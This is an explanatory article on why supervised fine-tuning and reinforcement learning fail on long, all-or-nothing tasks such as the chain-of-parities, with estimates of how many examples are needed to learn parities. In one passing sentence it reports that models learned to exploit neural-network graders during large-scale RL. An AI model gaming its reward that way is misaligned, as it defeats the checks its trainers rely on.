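# Sequence tasks that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning can learn from little data

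## Training a model by demonstration and by reward

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then train it further on the tasks they care about. Most of this further training uses one or both of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked examples. In the form of reinforcement learning (RL) common for tasks with right and wrong answers, the model writes its own outputs, a program checks and scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers often use one method after the other. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes training the language model Mellum 2 with SFT and then with RL that used programmatic checks.

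Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) can both fail on tasks that require a long output with every step correct and that come with few worked examples. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) built such a task from parities (whether the number of ones among some bits is odd or even) and argued that SFT, RL and the two in sequence all fail on it. A small model learned the task when it was shown part of each solution during training.

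A negative result shows only that a given learner does not learn the task from a given starting model with a given budget of examples, attempts and computing. The same task can become learnable with a different starting model or a reward that is easier to earn.

### One token at a time

Language models read and write text as tokens, units that are usually a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Generation is autoregressive: the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one of them, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $m$ tokens, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of the whole output as a product:

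$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and everything written so far. Suppose only one output is acceptable and the model puts probability 0.99 on the right token at every position. It will get a 10-token output right about 90% of the time and a 500-token output less than 1% of the time. (Real tasks are usually kinder than this, because many wordings are acceptable.)

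After pretraining, a network only continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, gives the example that a network asked "What is the capital of France?" may produce a similar question about Germany. The book uses the term "base model" only for this kind of network. For RL, it is more useful to define the base model slightly more broadly, as the model at the start of RL, whether or not it has already been through SFT.

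Models do better on many tasks when they write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before or as part of the answer. The product formula shows why this can help. Each written step becomes part of the context for the next token, so a hard prediction is split into several easy ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to carry out additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, a leading model at the time, failed at even four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, a related model trained to write out its reasoning, managed over 100. However, writing out the steps makes the output longer, which leaves more places for errors.

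### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a prompt together with a full correct output, reasoning steps included. SFT adjusts the model to raise the probability of each demonstrated output, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log p(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)})$$

over all demonstrations $i$. The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so every token contributes its own penalty. A correct token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.99 adds only 0.01. The feedback is therefore dense. A demonstration of a thousand tokens contains a thousand small corrections, each made with the correct earlier steps in view.

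SFT needs enough demonstrations. A model can reach a low loss on the training examples by learning the rule behind the steps or by memorising those particular steps, and with few examples memorisation is a real danger. Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. After training, the model was worse at competition mathematics than before. RL on the same problems brought only marginal gains.

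Collecting more demonstrations takes money and time, in amounts that depend heavily on the task. For *OpenCUA* (2025), a project on models that operate computers, annotators recorded 22,000 everyday tasks in six months. The whole dataset cost about $32,000, or roughly $1.50 per task, including reasoning text that a model added afterwards. That is cheap, but nearly anyone can demonstrate how to use a spreadsheet, while few people can write out a long proof. Amani and colleagues note that expert demonstrations are harder to obtain for longer outputs. A stronger model can write the demonstrations instead, as in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, if one exists that already solves the task.

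### Learning from a checker

RL needs only prompts and a way to check outputs, not worked outputs. The model writes several outputs, called rollouts, for each prompt. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe the procedure as "guess-and-check". After the rollouts are scored, training continues with the same next-token loss as before, but with each sequence weighted by its reward. If a correct output scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this amounts to SFT on the model's own correct outputs. Most algorithms in use also make outputs that score below average less likely. RL also differs from SFT in that the trainer draws new samples after every update or every few updates, so the training data change along with the model (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*,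 2025).

The best-known case is *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The training used no SFT. Each update used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The starting figure matters as much as the final one because the base model could already solve roughly one such problem in six.

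Guo and colleagues used an outcome reward for correctness, which is a score that depends only on the finished output, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Depending on the checker, "correct" may refer to the final answer alone or to every step of the chain of thought. An outcome reward is easy to compute wherever an automatic checker exists, but it doesn't show which step caused a failure. A process reward scores the output after each step, based on whether it is correct so far. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), process rewards give denser feedback but are harder to collect and easier to exploit when badly specified.

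Step-by-step marks are hard to collect for difficult problems. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours marking model solutions line by line for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step marking. A neural network can do the marking instead, but Guo and colleagues did not use one for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders during large-scale RL. RL for mathematics and code therefore often uses outcome rewards alone.

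The weakness of an outcome reward is that it can be sparse, meaning it is zero for almost every output the model is likely to produce. Unlike SFT, RL does not supply the model with correct outputs, so the model must produce them by chance at least occasionally in order to learn.

The usual measure of how often a model succeeds is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability $p$, then, as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out,

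$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is the chance that a sample succeeds, a set of 64 samples contains at least one success nearly half the time when $p$ is 1%, but less than 1% of the time when $p$ is 0.01%.

An average success rate can hide large differences in difficulty between problems. One text-only base model in *RL Starts before RL* (2026) had a pass@1 of 18.41% and a pass@64 of 80.37%. The problems varied widely in difficulty for this model, since an 18% chance per sample on every problem would have put pass@64 at almost 100%. About a fifth of the problems would typically yield no correct output in 64 tries. With 16 rollouts per problem, as in the DeepSeek training, about 35% of the groups would contain no correct output.

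Pass@k can overstate a model's ability, because a model can reach the right number by wrong reasoning, and more samples mean more lucky guesses. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for this by reading the chains of thought for 25 school-level problems that their base model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one correct chain for 24 of the problems, so luck played only a small part there. They also point out that with an astronomically large $k$, even uniformly random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. A success rate above zero therefore helps RL only if successes appear within the number of rollouts the training budget allows.

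### A long calculation with one final check

For example, a model might be given a ledger with 100 entries and asked to write the balance after each one. Each entry changes the balance by the stated amount minus a charge. The charge depends on the entry and on the balance so far, by a rule that nobody has written down. A checker scores the finished column, returning 1 if every balance is right and 0 otherwise.

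RL struggles here because successes are too rare. Amani and colleagues observe that if the model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$, so it succeeds once in $p^{-n}$ attempts on average. For a ledger of 100 steps, that means about one success in 38,000 attempts at $p = 0.9$. At $p = 0.5$ it means about one in $10^{30}$, which is more attempts than any training run could make.

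Whether SFT can learn the task is less clear, and depends on how complex the rule is. Each worked ledger applies the rule 100 times, so even a few ledgers provide hundreds of examples. If the charge is a flat fee, a couple of ledgers will be enough. But if it depends on an intricate combination of digits, a few may not be enough, and the model can reproduce them all and still get the next one wrong. Both SFT and RL can therefore fail when the rule is intricate and there are few worked ledgers.

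The example depends on the hidden rule, because length alone is not much of an obstacle. Sinha and colleagues tested the ordinary version, a running sum. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the updated total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without a chain of thought, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Under the same $p^n$ assumption, a model at 99% per step has even odds of finishing about 69 steps, and one at 99.9% about 693. When the rule is familiar, small gains in $p$ therefore let a model finish much longer tasks. In 2025, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn by writing out its reasoning.

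Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show most clearly how much the starting point and the reward matter. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, they used RL to train several models to produce one particular film quotation, with a reward only for the exact words. Qwen2-7B went from producing it 3.5% of the time to 99.9%, while Qwen2-1.5B went from 0.3% to 0.7%.

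They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem that it solved about 4% of the time. An outcome reward raised this to 10%, and partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92%. The model was trained and tested on the same problem, so the result is not evidence of general skill, but it does show that when RL fails to learn a task, the reward may be the reason. A version of the model that the team had first trained away from the answer stayed at 0% under both rewards, so partial credit is not always enough.

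Other changes can have the same effect. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model at first wrote no fully correct programs for a family of coding problems. It found the key strategy after a warm-up phase that gave credit for each test passed. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) kept the same reward function and added easier problems to the training set. This worked where several more complex methods had failed to raise the reward above zero.

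The number of samples RL needs also depends on the permitted length of an output. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) divides the token limit by the average number of tokens the base model needs to reach a first correct solution. As this ratio approaches zero, the number of samples needed grows very rapidly. In the paper's experiments, learning was most efficient at a ratio between 1.5 and 2.

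One open question is which real tasks resemble the ledger task, since an invented rule and an all-or-nothing checker are easy to assume but may be rare in practice.

Another question is in what sense sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, causes these failures. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, to compute parities, and attribute the failures to too few samples rather than too small a network. But *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traces the failure of ordinary fine-tuning on multi-digit multiplication to training getting stuck in a poor solution, so we cannot assume that a shortage of examples is the cause whenever SFT fails.

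Errors in earlier steps can affect later ones, but the formula $p^n$ treats the steps as independent and equally likely to succeed. Sinha and colleagues found that models without a chain of thought made more errors once their earlier errors were in the context. In the ledger, a wrong balance on line 3 carries into every line after it.

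## The chain-of-parities task

Amani and colleagues built the chain-of-parities task, which resembles the ledger with every entry and balance reduced to a single bit. A person can work through a short case in a minute, and simple counting gives the odds of guessing a correct output.

### XOR and parity

The task uses one operation on bits, XOR (short for "exclusive or" and written $\oplus$). The XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 if they are equal:

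$$0 \oplus 0 = 0, \quad 0 \oplus 1 = 1, \quad 1 \oplus 0 = 1, \quad 1 \oplus 1 = 0$$

Parity extends this to any number of bits. It is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. XORing the bits in any order gives their parity. For example, $1 \oplus 1 \oplus 0 \oplus 1 = 1$ because three of the bits are 1. The degree of a parity is the number of bits it involves, which is 4 here.

Parity is hard to learn from examples because knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict it. If the parity depends on three random bits, a learner that has found two of them still predicts no better than chance, since the third is equally likely to make the parity odd or even. By contrast, the majority of three random bits can be predicted better than chance from any two of them.

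### The rule and a worked example

The input is a string of $L$ random bits, $X_1, \ldots, X_L$. The model has to write $2L$ bits in the order $Y_1, Z_1, Y_2, Z_2, \ldots, Y_L, Z_L$. It may write either value for each $Y_i$. Each $Z_i$ has to obey the rule

$$Z_i = Z_{i-1} \oplus Y_i \oplus X_i, \qquad Z_0 = 0$$

In ledger terms, $X_i$ is the entry, $Z_i$ is the balance after it, and $Y_i$ is an extra amount that the bookkeeper makes up and then has to account for.

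Suppose $L = 3$, the input is 101, and the model happens to choose 011 for its $Y$ bits. The $Z$ bits then follow one at a time:

| Step | Previous $Z$ | $Y$ (free choice) | $X$ (input) | New $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Writing each $Y$ followed by its $Z$ gives the output 0 1 1 0 1 0. If the model had chosen 000 for its $Y$ bits, the correct output would have been 0 1 0 1 0 0.

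Each $Z_i$ is also the parity of all the $X$ and $Y$ bits up to position $i$, so $Z_{16}$ depends on 32 bits. Once $Z_{15}$ is written, though, $Z_{16}$ can be computed from just three bits, $Z_{15}$, $X_{16}$ and $Y_{16}$. The first step involves only two bits because $Z_0$ is always 0. A sequence of length $L$ therefore contains one parity of degree 2 and $L-1$ parities of degree 3.

Without the $Y$ bits, every step would have degree at most 2, and the task would be an ordinary running parity, which transformers can learn. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to multiply sequences of elements from finite groups, the simplest case of which is running parity. Models that wrote down the running product after each element reached perfect accuracy at every input length. A transformer can evidently carry a value through a long chain, so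 a failure on the chain-of-parities is probably due more to the training than to the architecture.

### The odds of guessing a valid output

There are $2^{2L}$ strings of the right length. Once the model has chosen its $Y$ bits, only one set of $Z$ bits is correct, so there are $2^L$ valid outputs, one for each choice of $Y$. A random string is valid with probability

$$\frac{2^L}{2^{2L}} = 2^{-L}$$

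At $L = 3$, this is 8 strings out of 64, or 1 in 8. At $L = 16$, the length in the experiment, it is 65,536 out of about 4.3 billion, or 1 in 65,536. Valid outputs make up a smaller fraction of all strings as $L$ grows.

Amani and colleagues took the idea from an older RL problem, the "Blind Cliffwalk". Schaul, Quan and colleagues used it to study rare rewards in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015). An agent has to pick the right one of two actions $n$ times in a row. A wrong action ends the attempt, and the only reward comes at the end, so random play succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$. Schaul and colleagues showed that an agent can learn exponentially faster by replaying its stored experiences in a good order, if they include a success. One success is enough to show the agent every right action, because the right actions in the Cliffwalk never change. In the chain-of-parities, the correct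 bits depend on the input, so remembering a correct output for one input does not solve the next.

The free choice of $Y$ also creates a shortcut. A model that copies each $X_i$ into $Y_i$ and writes 0 for every $Z_i$ is always right, because $Y_i \oplus X_i$ is then always 0 and the running parity stays 0. For the input 101, this gives 1 0 0 0 1 0, which is a correct answer. So when RL fails on the task, the reason can't be that every winning strategy is complicated. The shortcut also means that a perfect score does not prove that a model has learned to compute parities.

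The shortcut is of little use in SFT because Amani and colleagues drew the demonstrations uniformly at random. The $Y$ bits almost never match the input, so the model has to predict the $Z$ bits that follow from whichever $Y$ bits were drawn.

### What a demonstration can teach

At $L = 16$, a demonstration contains 32 output bits. Half of them are $Y$ bits, which are coin tosses. No amount of training on other examples will help a model predict them, so as targets they teach SFT nothing about the rule. (The model still has to read them, since each one affects the next $Z$.)

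If each bit is one token, a model that has learned only the format gives every bit a probability of 0.5, so its SFT loss is $32 \times 0.69$, or about 22.2, per demonstration. Learning the rule perfectly would halve this to about 11.1, because the loss on each of the 16 random $Y$ bits would still be 0.69. The model could get below that on the training set only by memorising those bits, which would be useless on a new input.

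Memorising whole answers would not help a model much either, because a training set of 1,024 demonstrations covers at most one in 64 of the 65,536 possible inputs of length 16.

### Three claims about the task

Amani and colleagues make three claims, each with a short argument:

- SFT fails when the training set is small. Nearly all the steps are parities of degree 3, and theoretical results suggest that learning these takes more examples than the training set contains.
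- RL fails for the same reason as on the ledger: fully correct sequences are too rare.
- SFT followed by RL fails because SFT on a small training set leaves the model guessing the $Z$ bits, so RL starts with the same hopeless odds.

The claim about the combination depends on the claim about SFT. If SFT taught the model even part of the rule, the odds at the start of RL would be much better than $2^{-L}$.

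Amani and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about SFT also simplifies the problem by treating the parity at each step as a separate learning problem. One model actually learns all the steps together, which could make the task harder, because the steps interfere, or easier, because they share information. The difference could be large at $L = 16$, where a model that learns each position separately has 1,024 examples of each rule, while one that learns the rule shared by positions 2 to 16 has 15,360 examples of it. None of the three claims is a theorem about language models, so each needs testing.

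### The failing run

Amani and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a language model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and 1,024 demonstrations of length 16. They first ran SFT on the demonstrations to teach the model the format. Then they ran RL with a reward of 1 for a fully correct sequence and 0.1 for a sequence with the right number of bits but at least one error. Such a sequence received 0.1 whether it had 15 correct $Z$ bits or none.

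The reward stayed at about 0.1 throughout, on both the training inputs and new ones. The same model learned the task in under 700 updates when given partial solutions during training, so the model and the data did not by themselves make the task unlearnable.

The RL algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each rollout's score with the average for the same prompt. If all the rollouts for a prompt score 0.1, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from them. The RL runs generally used 8 rollouts per prompt, a batch size of 256, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and, unless otherwise noted, at least 10,000 updates.

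These settings allow a rough estimate of how many successes the model would have had by luck. Each update used 256 rollouts if the batch size counts outputs, or 2,048 if it counts prompts, for a total of 2.6 million or 20.5 million rollouts over 10,000 updates. At odds of 1 in 65,536, pure guessing would have produced about 39 correct outputs in the first case and about 312 in the second. So RL training probably produced some successes, but on average only one every 256 updates or one every 32. Each would have provided roughly as much information about the rule as one more demonstration, and 1,024 demonstrations had not been enough.

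### How much the plateau shows

If a fraction $q$ of the outputs is fully correct and the rest have the right format, the average reward is $0.1 + 0.9q$. A plateau at 0.1 shows that nearly every output had the right format and very few were correct. Even a 10% success rate would have raised the average reward to 0.19.

The plateau alone does not quite establish Amani and colleagues' conclusion that the model had retained only the format. A model that got each $Z$ bit right 75% of the time, independently, would have learned a good deal about the rule, but it would complete all 16 steps correctly only 1% of the time. Its average reward would be 0.109, which is hard to tell from 0.1 on a graph.

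RL's lack of progress is better evidence. At a 1% success rate, every update would have included at least two or three correct outputs on average, and RL can usually build on that. A curve that stays flat for thousands of updates suggests that the model was close to guessing. The accuracy on individual $Z$ bits after SFT would show whether it was, but the paper does not report any SFT accuracy for this task. Nor does it show a run of RL without SFT. Of the three claims, only the one about the combination was tested directly. The evidence on SFT is indirect: models began RL after SFT with a reward near 0.1. RL alone would start from a model that had seen no demonstrations, so we can infer that it is unlikely to do better than the combination.

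The experiment also covers only one model, one length and one training set size. The claims are about how difficulty grows with length, which cannot be tested at a single length. We also do not know whether 2,000 or 200,000 demonstrations would have been enough, or whether a larger model would have learned the task from 1,024.

More SFT on the same demonstrations might have helped too. Amani and colleagues used a validation set to choose how long to run SFT, but do not say how many passes over the data they trained the parity model for, which could matter a lot. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for a fixed number of updates, many passes over a small set of long reasoning examples gave substantially better results than fewer passes over a larger set. This held for all the models and benchmarks in the study, but it is unclear whether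 it carries over to random bits, where half of each demonstration is noise.

A flat reward curve can still rise later. *RL Grokking Recipe* describes runs in which the success rate stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. This happened with models from two families, and on both bouncing-ball simulations and artificial puzzles. The success rate in the chain-of-parities run might also have risen eventually, although the estimate of a few dozen to a few hundred lucky successes gives little reason to expect it.

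SFT followed by RL can succeed on other parity tasks. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token in sequences that ended with the parity of the input bits. Some sequences were long, with the intermediate steps written out, and the others were short. In the runs where a quarter were long, the model's most likely answer after this first stage was no better than a random guess. RL then raised its accuracy to 100% after only a handful of sequences. The long sequences had taught the model a working method that it used some of the time, so RL only had to make it use that method more often. In the chain-of-parities task, every demonstration includes the intermediate steps, but the model apparently never learned to carry them out, so RL had no working method to reinforce.

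## Why a small set of demonstrations is not enough

Amani and colleagues argue that SFT fails on the chain-of-parities because parities of degree 3 need more examples than their 1,024 demonstrations provide. But the number of examples needed, called the sample complexity, depends heavily on the learner. For the last step of their task, some learners need only 14 examples or a few dozen, while others need more than 2,000.

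### Enough information to identify the rule

Before writing $Z_{16}$, the model has 47 bits in view: the 16 input bits, the 16 $Y$ bits and the 15 earlier $Z$ bits. The correct value is the XOR of three of them, $Z_{15}$, $X_{16}$ and $Y_{16}$. Suppose a learner knows that exactly three visible bits matter, but not which three. The number of candidate rules is then

$$\binom{47}{3} = \frac{47 \times 46 \times 45}{6} = 16{,}215$$

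Each demonstration gives one example of the last step. A wrong rule predicts the right bit half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules. After 14 examples, about one wrong rule remains on average. After 24, the chance that any remains is about one in a thousand. No learner can reliably identify the rule from fewer than about 14 examples, because each example gives at most one bit of information about the rule, and singling out one rule among 16,215 takes 14 bits.

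*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that this limit is of order $k \log d$ for a parity of degree $k$ among $d$ bits. It hardly grows with the number of visible bits, so doubling them from 47 to 94 would add only about three examples. In this sense, 1,024 demonstrations are far more than enough.

### A fast algorithm that needs a few dozen examples

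Trying every candidate is quick for 16,215 rules but soon becomes impractical. With 100 bits and degree 10, there are 17 trillion.

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of removing unknowns one at a time, can find the parity much faster. It works because XOR is addition in an arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$. Each visible bit gets an unknown coefficient, which is 1 if the bit belongs to the parity and 0 if it does not, and each example becomes a linear equation in those unknowns.

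If all 47 visible bits varied freely, slightly more than 47 examples would determine the coefficients. In the chain-of-parities, fewer than 40 are usually enough, because the 15 earlier $Z$ bits follow from the $X$ and $Y$ bits, and only 32 bits vary freely. This dependence also gives the equations more than one solution. For example, the parity of all the $X$ and $Y$ bits gives the same $Z_{16}$ as the three-bit rule on every correct chain. Elimination does not require knowing the degree and works as well for 30 relevant bits as for three.

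If SFT fails here, the cause must be how gradient training uses the examples, because the demonstrations contain enough information and a fast algorithm for the problem exists.

Gaussian elimination depends on clean data, since a single wrong label can change the whole solution. Barak and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers believed finding a parity with even a small share of wrong labels takes a number of computing steps that grows as a power of $d$, with an exponent proportional to $k$. This conjecture dates from 2003 and several cryptographic schemes rely on it, but a fast enough algorithm could disprove it. The argument about SFT does not need the conjecture, because the demonstrations contain no errors. It relies on lower bounds that are proved without any such assumption but hold only for one class of learners.

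### Learners that see only averages

Members of this class are called statistical query (SQ) learners, and the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced them in the 1990s. An SQ learner never sees an individual example. It submits a query, which is a function $q$ that turns an example with input $x$ and label $y$ into a number between $-1$ and 1. In return it receives a value $v$ close to the average of $q$ over all possible examples. The value may be off by up to a tolerance $\tau$:

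$$\left| v - \mathbb{E}[q(x,y)] \right| \le \tau$$

Gradient training works similarly, changing the parameters at each update according to the gradient. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with one parameter, averaged over a batch of examples, so it is much like the answer to one query. An average over $m$ examples typically differs from the true average by around $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a tolerance of $\tau$ requires about $1/\tau^2$ examples. Gaussian elimination is not an SQ method, because it combines individual examples exactly.

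Averages are a poor way to find a parity. To see why, write the bits as $+1$ and $-1$, so that the parity $\chi_S$ of a set $S$ of bits is their product. If $S$ and $T$ are two different sets of independent random bits, then $\chi_S \chi_T$ is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the sets. It is $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\chi_S \chi_T] = 0 \quad \text{whenever } S \neq T$$

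Distinct parities are uncorrelated, so only the correct triple correlates with the correct labels. A learner that tests the triple $Z_{15}$, $X_{16}$, $Y_3$ finds no correlation, even though two of the three bits are right. It would get the same result for a triple with no right bits.

Cleverer queries help less than one might hope. Since the label has only two values, the part of a query's answer that depends on the unknown rule is a correlation between the label and some function $g$ of the input, with values between $-1$ and 1. Because the parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of their correlations with $g$ add up to at most 1:

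$$\sum_S \left( \mathbb{E}[g\,\chi_S] \right)^2 \le 1$$

At most $1/\tau^2$ parities can therefore correlate with $g$ by more than $\tau$. For all the others, 0 is an acceptable answer to the query. An answer of 0 rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates, so a learner may need about $\tau^2 \binom{d}{k}$ queries to find the right one. With a tolerance of 0.1 and 16,215 candidates, that is about 160 queries. In general, the number of queries divided by $\tau^2$ must be at least of order $d^k$ for a fixed degree $k$.

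These tasks are hard to learn because they have no easier part to learn first. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare a single parity of degree 4 with a sum of four parities of degrees 1 to 4, each extending the last by one bit. By their analysis, with $d$ input bits, training takes about $d^3$ updates for the single parity and about $d$ for the sum, because each bit found in the sum makes the next one easier to find.

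### How many examples gradient training needs

The SQ bound counts queries, so converting it to a number of examples takes a further step. A neuron in an ordinary network responds to a weighted sum of many bits rather than computing a parity, so it correlates slightly with a great many parities at once. This gives training a faint signal. According to Abbe and colleagues, the signal at the start of training is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ for the relevant bits and $d^{-(k+1)/2}$ for the rest.

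For degree 3 and 47 bits, leaving out constant factors, the signal is $1/47$, or about 0.021, for a relevant bit and about 0.0005 for an irrelevant one. With 1,024 examples, the random error in an average is about 0.031, which is larger than either signal. The error shrinks to the size of the relevant bit's signal at $47^2 = 2{,}209$ examples. For degree $k$ and $d$ bits, the same reasoning gives about $d^{k-1}$ examples.

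Some gradient methods reach this figure. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof that a two-layer network can learn a parity of degree $k$ from about $d^{k-1}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier guarantee for a network of similar width, from Barak and colleagues, was about $d^{k+1}$. Kou and colleagues used sign-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on one batch of examples after another. Sign-SGD moves each weight up or down by a fixed amount, depending only on the sign of its gradient entry. Entries below a threshold count as zero, which removes much of the noise from irrelevant bits.

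In this set-up, each example counts as $d$ queries per neuron, because each neuron has one weight for every input bit. The number of neurons depends on $k$ but not on $d$, so about $d^{k-1}$ examples amount to about $d^k$ queries, which matches the SQ lower bound. However, the network was designed for this problem. Each neuron raises its weighted sum to the power $k$, so the degree of the parity is built into the design.

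Other gradient-trained learners can need far more examples. Abbe and colleagues note that kernel methods, which fit a weighted combination of features fixed in advance, need on the order of $d^k$. The table gives the estimates for the last step of the chain, with all unknown constants set to 1.

| Learner | Order of growth | Examples for $d = 47$, $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any learner, with unlimited computing | $k \log d$ | about 14 |
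| Gaussian elimination | $d$ | a few dozen |
| Gradient training that reuses examples (conjecture) | $d^{k/2}$ | about 320 |
| Gradient training on fresh examples | $d^{k-1}$ | about 2,200 |
| Kernel methods | $d^k$ | about 104,000 |

### How far the estimate fits the failing run

The estimate of 2,209 is too rough to explain the failure with 1,024 demonstrations. The two numbers differ by only a factor of about two, and results of this kind describe how the requirement grows, not its exact size. The true number for a particular network could easily be 500 or 20,000.

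The estimated number of examples needed also depends on which bits are counted. Amani and colleagues state it as at least of order $L^{k-1}$ for $L$ input bits. For $L = 16$ and degree $k = 3$, that is only 256, a quarter of the 1,024 examples they had. The estimate exceeds 1,024 only if the count includes the $Y$ and $Z$ bits, which the model also has to search through.

Fewer bits are visible at earlier steps. Step $i$ has $15 + 2i$ visible bits, so step 2 has 19 and step 8 has 31. The squares of these counts are 361 and 961, both below 1,024, but the estimate for step 9 is 1,089. Taken literally, the theory predicts that SFT would teach the model the first eight steps but leave it at chance on the other eight.

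Such a model would complete a whole chain once in 256 attempts, rather than once in 65,536. With at least 256 rollouts per update, RL would have started with an average of at least one success per update, and would probably have improved from there. But the reward stayed flat for thousands of updates, so the model had probably learned less than the literal estimate implies. That estimate looks too optimistic for this model, at least with the amount of SFT it received.

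The estimate fits even less well if the model applies what it learns at one step to the others. Steps 2 to 16 share a rule, and the 15,360 examples of that rule are seven times the estimate for the last step, so a model that treated these steps as one problem should have succeeded.

The layout of the sequence may make the rule difficult to share, though. If each bit is one token and nothing separates them, $Y_i$ is always one place before $Z_i$, and $Z_{i-1}$ is always two places before it. But $X_i$ is $16 + i$ places before $Z_i$, so the model has to look one place further back at each step. To use the shared rule, it must learn where to look as well as what to compute.

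### Bits that depend on each other

The theorems on network training assume that the visible bits are independent and uniformly random. The chain violates this assumption because the $X$ and $Y$ bits determine the earlier $Z$ bits.

This matters little for the SQ argument. On correct chains, two different triples still either always give the same value or agree exactly half the time. For example, $Z_5 \oplus Z_4$ always equals $X_5 \oplus Y_5$, so replacing one pair with the other doesn't change a triple's value. Merging all such duplicates leaves more than 14,000 distinct rules. No other triple duplicates the correct one, so a triple with two right bits still agrees with it exactly half the time and gives no hint of the third.

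The estimates for neural networks are less certain, because a neuron's response depends on how all 47 bits vary together. In other settings, dependence between input bits has made parities much easier to learn. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) describes experiments in which the input variables fell into clusters and the label was the parity of three hidden bits. Once there were many input variables, adding more left the number of examples needed roughly constant. If the bits were independent, theory would predict that the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of input variables.

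Dependence between successive examples can help too. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026), a network learned the parity of five bits out of 50 from a moderate number of examples generated by a random walk, where each input differs slightly from the one before. If only one bit flips and the label changes, that bit must be one of the five. Independent examples almost never differ in just one bit, so they rarely allow this comparison.

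The chain has neither of these structures, because its demonstrations are independent of one another and its dependent bits are exact XORs of other bits rather than noisy copies. So these results show that the independence assumption can matter a great deal, but they don't show whether the dependence in the chain helps or hurts.

### Going over the same examples many times

The figure $d^{k-1}$ applies to training that uses each example once. Fine-tuning on a small set usually makes several passes over it, and later passes can extract information that the first did not. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that with reuse, the best possible figure for parities of degree 2 or more falls to about $d^{k/2}$. For the last step of the chain, this is about 320, well below 1,024. If the conjecture applied to the language model with a constant near 1, its SFT could have succeeded.

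Experiments with small networks confirm that reusing examples can greatly reduce the number needed. Barak and colleagues found that SGD could learn parities from far fewer than $d^k$ examples if it made many passes over them and used weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. In some of these runs, the network fitted the training set first and solved new inputs only much later. A short run of SFT could therefore end when the model has only memorised its training examples.

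Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) explored this systematically in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, with about 200,000 training runs on two-layer networks. In one setting, the networks had to learn a parity of degree 4 on 100 input bits from 2,000 examples. The estimate of $d^{k-1}$ for a single pass is a million examples, and even the conjecture for reuse gives 10,000. Yet with some network widths, at least 96% of the runs in this setting reached a test error of 10% or less. Each run lasted up to 100,000 updates of 32 examples, or about 1,600 passes over the data.

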